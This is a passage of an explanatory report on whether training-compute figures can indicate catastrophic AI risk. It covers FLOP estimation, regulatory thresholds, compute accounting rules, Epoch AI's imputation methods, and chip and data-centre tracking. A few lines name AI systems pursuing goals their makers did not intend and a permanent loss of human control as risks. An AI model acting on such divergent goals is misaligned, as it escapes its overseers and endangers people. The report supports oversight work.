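# Using compute data to assess long-term catastrophic risk from AI

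## What compute is and why governments would count it

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A developer trains it by feeding it data while a program keeps adjusting the parameters so that the model makes fewer errors. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, which specialised chips in large data centres carry out. Outsiders can find and count the chips, buildings and power lines. It is harder to establish what a finished model can do, and harder still to establish how much harm it might cause. Governments that worry about catastrophe from AI have therefore turned to what they can count, but it is unclear how much they can learn about the risk this way.

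### Operations, rates and uses

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. FLOP/s, or operations per second, instead measures how fast hardware performs them.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give an example with the A100, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA rates at 312 trillion FLOP/s. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running flat out for a week performs

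312 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 604,800 s ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

Ten thousand A100s would perform 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP in the same week. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any run that Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, had on record when it compiled its summary. A single A100 would need more than 2.6 million weeks to do that much work, and in practice a good deal longer, because chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

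People often confuse the total with the rate, partly because "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" look alike. In the discussion under a forum post titled *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*, one researcher complained that readers often mistook published training compute figures for a measure of performance. The mistake matters in law. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, that set thresholds of both kinds: a total of 10^26 operations for a model, and a rate of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

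Developers use their chips for training, experiments and inference. Training produces the model. Experiments happen before and alongside training, and include smaller trial runs, generating artificial training data, and developing models that the company never releases. Inference means running a finished model, which takes few operations per answer but may have to serve millions of people.

The split among these uses varies by company. Sastry and colleagues held that most AI compute goes to inference, citing estimates of 90% at Amazon's cloud business and 60% of the energy that Google used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021. Those companies provide search, translation and other services to very large numbers of people. The split is different at the companies that build the most capable models. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for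 research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, less than a third of which went to serving customers.

Even within research and development, the training run that produces the released model accounts for a small share of compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The final run's share of operations is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently than a long planned run does. Still, a government that knows only a model's training compute knows about a small part of the effort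 behind it, and it cannot tell the three uses apart from a company's chip count alone.

### Why nobody can measure the danger directly

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of very large harm, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control, from the misuse or behaviour of AI. The extreme risks that Sastry and colleagues list include biological weapons, threats to international stability, systems that deliberately cause harm because their goals differ from what their makers intended, and, at the most extreme, human extinction.

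Most law deals with harm after it happens, through fines and damages. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, argue that this fails when the harm is too large for anyone to compensate, and that such cases may justify acting beforehand. Acting beforehand requires an estimate of the risk, which is hard to make for AI. Insurers can price fire risk from records of past fires, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to work out a frequency, and it is far from obvious how to extrapolate from the smaller incidents that have occurred. Much of the risk also depends on factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler point to the number and determination of malicious actors, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. They think a direct estimate of risk would be a better guide than compute if it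 could be made about as easily.

Testing a model's abilities avoids some of this, but it cannot be done until the model exists. Those abilities are not simply a matter of design. Sastry and colleagues note that a model's general error falls smoothly as compute grows, but its performance on a particular task can change suddenly and unexpectedly. A developer may therefore learn what a model can do only after training it. By then a thief could steal the file of its parameters, and a single copy can run on so little hardware that the authorities would have great trouble finding it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of AI will not be enough against the most severe risks and that governments must also watch development.

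Training compute is one of the few things a government could know about a model before the model exists. Heim and Koessler observe that developers plan large training runs carefully because the runs are expensive, and that they can calculate the number of operations in advance from the model's design and the amount of data.

### The chain from compute to risk

To get from that number to a judgement about catastrophe takes an inference in several steps:

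training compute → error → capability → risk

Researchers call a model's error on its training task its loss. For a language model, that task is usually predicting the next word of a text. As compute increases, loss falls along a regular curve known as a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to do better at things people care about, such as writing software or answering questions in biology. A more capable model can do more damage if people misuse it or if it pursues the wrong goals. It will also have more users who rely on it more heavily, so its failures will do more harm.

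Heim and Koessler defend this reasoning but acknowledge that none of the three correlations is perfect, so training compute can only be "a very crude proxy for risk". Even fairly strong correlations weaken when chained together. If, to use invented numbers, each step had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the two would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

The steps also differ in strength. Researchers have measured the relation between compute and loss many times, but each curve holds only for a given model design and training method, and methods improve. The relation between loss and capability is less regular. Some capabilities jump as loss falls, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks. How much risk a capability creates depends on conditions outside the model.

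The chain also concerns general-purpose models, and specialised systems can need far less compute. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outdid human experts with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. A dangerous specialised system might need just as little, so a low count does not show that a system is safe.

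Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look, which should then decide what safeguards each model needs. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes much the same case for compute as a trigger for reporting and testing, and the European Union's AI Act uses it in roughly this way. Heim and Koessler are answering, among others, a 2024 paper by Hooker, who questions whether compute tracks risk well and expects fixed limits to go out of date quickly. The dispute is over how strong the correlations are and how long they will last, and only evidence on each step can settle it.

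### Four properties that make compute countable

Besides compute, AI developers need data, algorithms (the methods of training) and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it is detectable, excludable (people can be denied access to it) and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a company that such oversight would cover. They rate the four ingredients and the resulting trained model as follows.

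| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the authors' judgement, but there are concrete reasons for those in the first column. Detectability, for example, follows from the scale of the facilities. Amazon had announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s, successors to the A100. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage or cooling. Facilities on this scale can cost billions of dollars and need permits and grid connections. However, finding a data centre doesn't reveal whether it is training a model, because most large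 data centres do ordinary computing and only the operator is in a position to know which jobs the machines are running. A determined government could also hide its chips underground, and developers may eventually learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Information is not excludable in this way. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Excludability matters most to a government that wants to deny compute to somebody. For a government that only wants to count compute, it is more useful that a chip busy with one job cannot do another at the same time. A stock of chips, unlike a stock of research papers, therefore limits how much its owner can compute in a year.

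Compute is easier to quantify than alternatives such as research talent. Citation counts are a poor measure of talent, since they vary by field and favour older researchers, but governments can count chips and look up their published speeds. Sastry and colleagues distinguish the capacity of a set of hardware from the number of operations that went into a given model. Each quantity helps to check the other. For example, an inspector can work out from a cluster's specifications whether it could have trained a model of the size its owner reports.

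Governments can count chips near their source because a few companies dominate the supply chain. According to the 2024 paper, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced grades of chip in 2020, the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC depends on, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market in data-centre AI chips. The paper warned that this could change, and there are signs that it is changing at the design stage. Downing reports that Anthropic has signed about $800 billion of contracts for both GPUs, which Nvidia sells, and TPUs, which are Google's own chips. An estimate of the world's AI compute based on Nvidia's sales would now miss a good part of it.

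### Visibility and the case for standard accounts

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for these properties. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. Allocation means steering compute towards some projects or countries and away from others, and enforcement means responding to those who break the rules. Only visibility is at issue here, but the other two depend on it, since a regulator cannot punish a breach it has not noticed. Visibility also matters between states. Sastry and colleagues cite the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created pressure in the United States to build more missiles, and they fear that large, opaque investments in compute could have a similar effect.

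*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian governments might lose control of military AI, still builds on this framework. For visibility, it requires evidence that reaches the overseer without being produced or handled by the operation under oversight. By that standard, a developer's own report of its compute is weak evidence, and a chipmaker's sales records or a power company's meter readings are better.

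Compute data from any source is of limited use if each party counts compute differently. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University made an early proposal to standardize the counting, modeled on financial accounting. Accountants share a set of principles, so a company with money in several banks can draw up one set of books, and investors can compare it with other companies. CSET found no such shared principles for compute. Large companies kept detailed internal logs and cloud providers gave customers tools for tracking use, but the records did not match across the industry, or sometimes even across divisions of the same company. CSET called on standards bodies, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to develop common rules with the companies that already had their own.

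Much of CSET's proposal is unrelated to catastrophic risk. CSET expected standard accounts of compute to save small companies from inventing their own, help measure AI's environmental impact, and show which researchers had too little access to compute. Its argument about risk starts from the observation that larger models sometimes show abilities that were entirely absent in smaller ones. New abilities may bring new dangers, so organisations should consider more safeguards and testing as their models grow. They can do that consistently only if they all measure size the same way, and CSET argued that a common count would permit "scale-sensitive risk management" within and between organisations. The argument is sound but limited. It assumes only that surprises are more likely at scales nobody has tried before, so it doesn't require anyone to know which ability will appear at which scale.

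There is some disagreement about how precisely training compute must be counted. No standard method existed in 2024, when Heim and Koessler judged that the details were not critical because the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5% in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. But Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguous rules could create loopholes for companies to exploit. The precision needed depends on what the count is for. At fourfold annual growth, leading models three years apart differ by a factor of 64, so an error of a factor of two would not lead anyone to confuse the old with the new. However, the same error could move a model across a legal limit.

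## Counting the compute behind a model

*Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, describes two ways to estimate how much compute went into a model. The first uses the model's size and the amount of data it was trained on to calculate how many operations the training required. The second uses the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run to calculate roughly how many operations the chips performed. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty comes from deciding which operations to count toward a model's total and from information that developers don't disclose.

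### Counting from parameters and data

For a language model, the usual formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is an estimate of how many operations the hardware does per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the program multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. Sevilla and colleagues argue that this backward pass often takes about twice as many operations as the prediction, which adds four more.

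Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, rounds the same sum to 4 × 10^25, and Epoch AI lists the model at 3.8 × 10^25, a difference too small to matter for most purposes.

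For newer designs in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, the formula should count only the parameters used per token. A commenter under the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for any one token. Using all 671 billion in the formula would overstate the training compute by a factor of 18.

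Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition together in one step, and some sources count the pair as a single operation. Epoch AI counts it as two, according to the notes in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart built on Epoch's database. Two accurate reports of the same training run could therefore differ by a factor of two.

### Counting from chips and time

The hardware formula is

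training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the fraction of their rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, so the run performs about

100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8,640,000 s ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

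Outsiders rarely know the utilisation. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical of large training runs, which would put this example between 2.6 × 10^26 and 4.3 × 10^26 operations. Outsiders also may not know the number format. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers as 1,979 trillion operations per second, about double the 16-bit figure. If the developer had trained in the 8-bit format at the same utilisation, the total would be 6.8 × 10^26 operations. Epoch's database makes no adjustment for format, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one.

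Estimating a model's training compute can require guessing details that the developer didn't disclose. OpenAI disclosed that training iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an older NVIDIA chip. Epoch AI estimated the total at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP by assuming 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, which were reasonable guesses that OpenAI had not confirmed.

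Epoch AI prefers to count from parameters and data when it can, because that avoids guessing the utilisation. The hardware method has a different advantage for governments because, as Heim and Koessler point out, a cloud company can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or the data, which the customer will want to keep secret.

### What belongs in the total

Either formula gives the compute for one training run, but a finished model usually depends on several. Pre-training first teaches a language model to predict text. Post-training then further adjusts the model's parameters, either by training on selected examples (fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers also use compute for work that influences what the model learns without directly changing its parameters.

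One such use is synthetic data, meaning training material that another model writes. In a joint 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute budget. GPT-4o, a stronger model, generated the data. The writers call phi-4 a relatively extreme case, but the practice is spreading. The makers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to generate practice environments, including the tools, tasks and marking schemes.

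Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", can leave much more compute uncounted. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, without which the student could not have existed. A full account would include the training of both models and the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs. Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Epoch AI put Behemoth's training at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP while it was still under way, and a count of the smaller models' own training runs would include none of that compute.

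Reinforcement learning often needs a reward model, a separate model that scores the main model's answers. To train one, developers may have to generate millions of answers. OpenAI researchers attributed much of a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to their reward models. Yet the Epoch and DeepMind paper found that regulators' compute counts left such models out.

Developers also use compute on experiments and abandoned runs, and leaving these out can change which of two models appears to have used more. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, the saving was in GPT-5's final run, and developing the model probably took more compute overall than developing its predecessor. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and much of the increase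 could have gone into experiments.

### Pre-training alone, or everything?

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training compute. They argued that known scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so nobody had evidence about what a total that included other compute would predict. They also considered fine-tuning too small to matter, since it usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They added that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a rule that covered fine-tuning would force them all to keep measuring and reporting their compute.

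The European Union did the opposite. Under an interpretive recital in its AI Act, the cumulative total includes compute used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

The argument from size is weaker than it was when the EU drafted its law. The Epoch and DeepMind writers agree that pre-training then made up 90% to 99% of training compute. Developers have since begun to use reinforcement learning on a large scale to teach models to reason through problems step by step. This stage took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training for R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and probably less than a tenth as much for OpenAI's o1. But the writers found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training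 compute grew four- or fivefold a year. They expected that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total.

Another tenfold increase from R1-Zero's level would have made reasoning training use twice as much compute as pre-training. But growth of tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year, cannot last. Once reasoning training uses a large part of a developer's chips, it can grow only about as fast as the supply of chips. Its current share of training compute is hard to estimate because leading developers seldom publish the split, and the figures for R1-Zero and o1 describe early reasoning models.

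The practical objection remains more convincing, but it mainly applies to companies that adapt somebody else's model. The original developer can count its own post-training once, before release, as the EU recital requires. The objection about scaling laws is also still partly valid, because an operation used for reasoning training may add much more capability than one used for pre-training, and a single total counts them equally. That seems a better reason to report the two separately than to leave one out.

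### Seven rules for the accounts

Casper and colleagues ask how a company could make its compute total look small. Their first and most important principle is to count all the compute a developer spends on the way to the final system, including the compute used to train any model it distills from. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of R1, a stronger model from which DeepSeek partly distilled V3.

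The table below shows how the approaches differ on the main items. The US order column uses a description of the standard method by researchers at Epoch and DeepMind, and the EU column includes draft guidance that the European Commission issued in 2025.

| Activity | Pre-training only | US order of 2023 | EU rules | All upstream compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
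| Post-training by the developer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic data | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Teacher model | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Earlier guidance from the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum also excluded discarded branches, where a developer trains a model in several directions and keeps one, and recomputation, where the hardware repeats a calculation because storing the first result would have taken too much memory. Casper and colleagues count both. There is a fair case for leaving recomputation out, since repeating a calculation adds nothing to what the model learns, but a total that covers everything the chips did is easier to check against the hardware. The difference may reflect who wrote the rules. The narrower ones came from an industry body, while one of the three people who wrote the wider ones works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call in 2023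 to pause the training of the most powerful systems.

Counting everything would be unworkable, so Casper and colleagues allow two exceptions. Developers may leave out the compute behind open models and data that they obtained for free, because the records for such resources are often poor and anyone can use them anyway. But a company could exploit this by releasing a half-finished model openly, resuming work on it and counting only the remaining compute. They therefore suggest that a developer should still count anything it released itself recently, for example in the six months before the project began.

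Developers may also leave out work that serves only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers, so that the rules do not discourage it. The boundary will be hard to enforce because some training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, makes the model both safer and more useful. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of GPT-6 Astra that "so much" of its compute goes into safety and alignment. Casper and colleagues would exempt only work with no side effect on capability, and would require the developer to justify each claim in a form an auditor could check.

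Two further principles deal with incomplete records. A company that buys answers from another company's closed model cannot know how many operations they took, so the first principle permits reasonable estimates, based for instance on the market price of compute. To prevent abuse, the second requires an itemised report that lists each activity, its purpose, the calculation and the reason for any estimate or exemption.

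They would also set separate limits for cost and compute, and exceeding either would bring a model under the rules. If regulators limited only one, a developer could shift its spending toward the other. Human-written data, for example, is expensive but takes almost no compute to produce, while machine-written data is the reverse. Finally, regulators should revise the limits and the accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months, because training methods change quickly.

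The itemised report may be the most useful of the seven for judging risk, because lawyers and forecasters need different totals and each can add up the items that suit their question. A wide count is harder to game, but it doesn't match the quantity used in the published scaling laws or in Epoch's database, which includes pre-training and post-training but leaves out synthetic data. A wide count can also include the same teacher model once for each of its students, so adding up these totals can overstate a company's overall use of compute. Even an itemised report requires some judgement, since Casper and colleagues concede that it is often unclear whether basic research, which may benefit many later models, belongs to any one of them.

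### Estimating what developers do not disclose

A standard for counting compute doesn't help when the figures are secret. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 models Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure. Many of the missing figures are for the newest leading models.

When a developer has disclosed something about a model's training, Epoch AI bases its estimate on that. The company behind Inflection-2 announced the model's total training compute, and the estimate for Grok-3 draws on the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and its owner Elon Musk. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided the known cost of training by a cloud company's rental price for chips. Comments that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train were vaguer, so Epoch AI could only conclude that the total lay between 1.1 × 10^25 and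 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI labels the compute estimates in its database by confidence. It expects the true value to lie within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one, with 90% probability in each case. For a "speculative" estimate of 10^26, that range runs from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27.

When a developer has disclosed almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its performance. It starts with models whose compute it knows and collects their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, then uses the curve to find the amount of compute that matches the score of the model in question. Each benchmark yields one estimate, and Epoch AI takes the median. This procedure, called imputation,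 produced the figures for GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25) and Claude 3 Opus (1.6 × 10^25).

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is respectable for a method that uses no information about a model's training, though the error was much larger for some models. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering and so may score higher than their training compute alone would explain. It also chose not to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models used to fit the curves. Training methods had improved in the meantime, so the estimate would probably have been too high.

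Epoch AI's imputed compute figures are a reasonable guide to the rough size of a training run, but they cannot serve as evidence that compute predicts capability. If a researcher plots benchmark scores against training compute and includes the imputed models, those points will lie close to the curve because Epoch AI used the curve to estimate their compute. They would lie close to it even if the real relation no longer held for models whose developers keep their compute secret.

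The procedure also hides models that perform much better than their compute would suggest, which are the exceptions a sceptic would most want to find. DeepSeek-V2 took about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but Epoch AI's method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 from the model's scores. If DeepSeek had kept the true figure secret, the database would have shown an ordinary model trained with nearly five times the compute.

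Small adjustments to an estimate can also introduce circular reasoning. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is used. Epoch AI entered 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead, partly because the model outperformed its predecessor, Inflection-2, which had used that much. The adjustment is small and may well be right, but it relies on the assumption that a better model needed at least as much compute.

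Imputed values do less harm in a study of how compute has grown over time. An Epoch AI study of Chinese training runs, for example, included imputed figures for eleven models. Even in such a study, better methods could make later runs look larger than they were, which would exaggerate the growth.

Researchers testing whether compute predicts capability should use only models whose compute is known from independent evidence. Epoch's database makes this possible because it records whether each figure came from the developer, a count of operations, hardware, cost or benchmarks. But a sample chosen this way leans towards older models and companies that publish their methods, and it will include few of the leading models that most concern governments.

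### The largest known training run

On present estimates, the largest known training run is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data, using Epoch's database, puts it at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. An undated Epoch AI summary of its own findings gives an older record of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. The summary covers some 3,200 models and the database now holds more than 3,700, so the summary probably predates the Astra estimate. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure for Astra of nearly 10^27 operations, which agrees with the database but may rest on the same estimate.

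The hardware formula offers a rough check. Brockman said that Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips, and Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said they were from its Grace Blackwell generation. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform 10^20 operations per second and take about 109 days to reach the estimated 9.4 × 10^26, or about half as long with 8-bit numbers. Both are plausible lengths for a training run, but the length of the actual run is not public, so the check shows only that the estimate is possible.

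It is also unclear whether the run's total was above or below 10^27. Even if the estimate deserved Epoch AI's highest confidence grade, the true total could be as low as 3.1 × 10^26, which is below the figure for Grok 4, or as high as 2.8 × 10^27.

Some outsiders think that other companies had already gone further. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A calculation in the discussion under *My picture of the present in AI* reaches the same number for an earlier Mythos model. It starts from the belief that each leading company had one to two gigawatts of computing capacity in late 2025, and assumes that 300 megawatts of it, enough for some 200,000 H100s, went to one training run. At 40% utilisation for three months, those chips would perform 1.3 × 10^27 operations with 8-bit numbers, or half as many with 16-bit numbers.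 Anthropic could therefore have carried out such a run, but the calculation doesn't show that it did, because the share of chips, the number format and the duration are all guesses.

The seven models with the highest compute estimates in Epoch's database all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic may be missing from that group more because of what it discloses than because of the size of its training runs.

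## Tracking chips, data centres and developers

Chip sales, building permits and electricity use let outsiders work out how much AI hardware exists, who owns it and roughly who uses it, even when a developer discloses nothing about its models. It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing at any moment.

### Chip sales and components

Chips differ in speed, so a plain count is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The speeds come from manufacturers' data sheets, and two chips with the same rated speed can perform quite differently on real work.

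Chip companies rarely publish how many units they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the numbers from revenue, prices, analysts, press reports and companies' comments to investors. Most of the 90% ranges run from about a third below the central estimate to half above it. The Nvidia estimates are the most reliable, because Nvidia has disclosed total shipments for two recent generations of chips. The estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least reliable. Known data centres full of Trainium chips set a minimum, but the central estimate depends on indirect evidence.

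By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than 13 million of them from Nvidia. Not all were running, because it takes time to build delivered chips into servers and install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The estimates differ widely because sales are growing so fast that recent deliveries make up a large share of all chips sold. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

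Component supply provides a check on the sales figures. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce, so the supply of it limits how many chips a company can make. This check is useful for assessing Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, whose sales outsiders know only from third-party estimates. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these figures imply that Huawei's chips would provide about 1% as much total computing power as Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, that share would rise to only about 11%. This estimate doesn't require sales figures from Huawei, but it does depend on a forecast of Chinese memory production.

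### Owners and their tenants

Researchers then assign the chips to owners, using chipmakers' disclosures about their customers, analysts' estimates and reports of large purchases. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

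This concentration helps a government, since five companies could account for most of the world's stock. But assigning chips to owners can go wrong. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the data set had counted about a million H100-equivalents twice, once as Oracle's and once under "Other". This inflated the world total by about 5% until it was corrected in April 2026. A buyer may also be based in a different country from its owners. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners.

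Who owns a chip is a poor guide to who uses it, because the two developers that governments watch most closely own almost none of their chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025, and has since added SpaceX and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes all these rented chips to the cloud companies. The cloud companies know how many chips each customer rented and for how long, but outsiders see little of this beyond the occasional leaked bill or announced contract.

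Even with the bills, it can be unclear which company's total a chip belongs in. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total, though they might add as much as 25%. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon and Google use to serve its models to their customers, so these are in Anthropic's total. If a government asked both companies for "your compute" without defining the term, their figures would measure slightly different things.

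### Satellite images, permits and power

Chips turn electricity into heat, and AI data centres produce so much that their cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database explains how analysts work from there. They buy satellite images, identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then

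IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources such as lighting. The analysts divide IT power by the power needed per chip, including its share of the server, to get the number of chips. If the types of chip are not public, they assume the owner used the kinds it had recently been buying.

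At a Google building in Omaha, the method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Where Epoch AI had a reference value for a site, its estimate fell between 77% and 118% of that value. The method is probably less accurate than this range suggests, because the analysts had adjusted it using the same reference values. They have also made large mistakes. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

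Building permits help to catch such errors. Most data centres have emergency diesel generators, and in the United States these need an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their power. The application may also include blueprints and the owner's name. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas site built for OpenAI, figures from six separate sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147. But permits describe plans, which companies change. Satellite images show what a company has actually built, so the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats them as a form of independent verification.

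As of 3 December 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary sites too small to attract attention. The method also reveals little about who is using a building. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, belongs to SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users, but photographs of the roof cannot show how they divide the data centre between them.

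### Judging Huawei's Horinger site from outside

Permits and company statements are scarcer in China, so studies of Chinese sites rely more on images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres.

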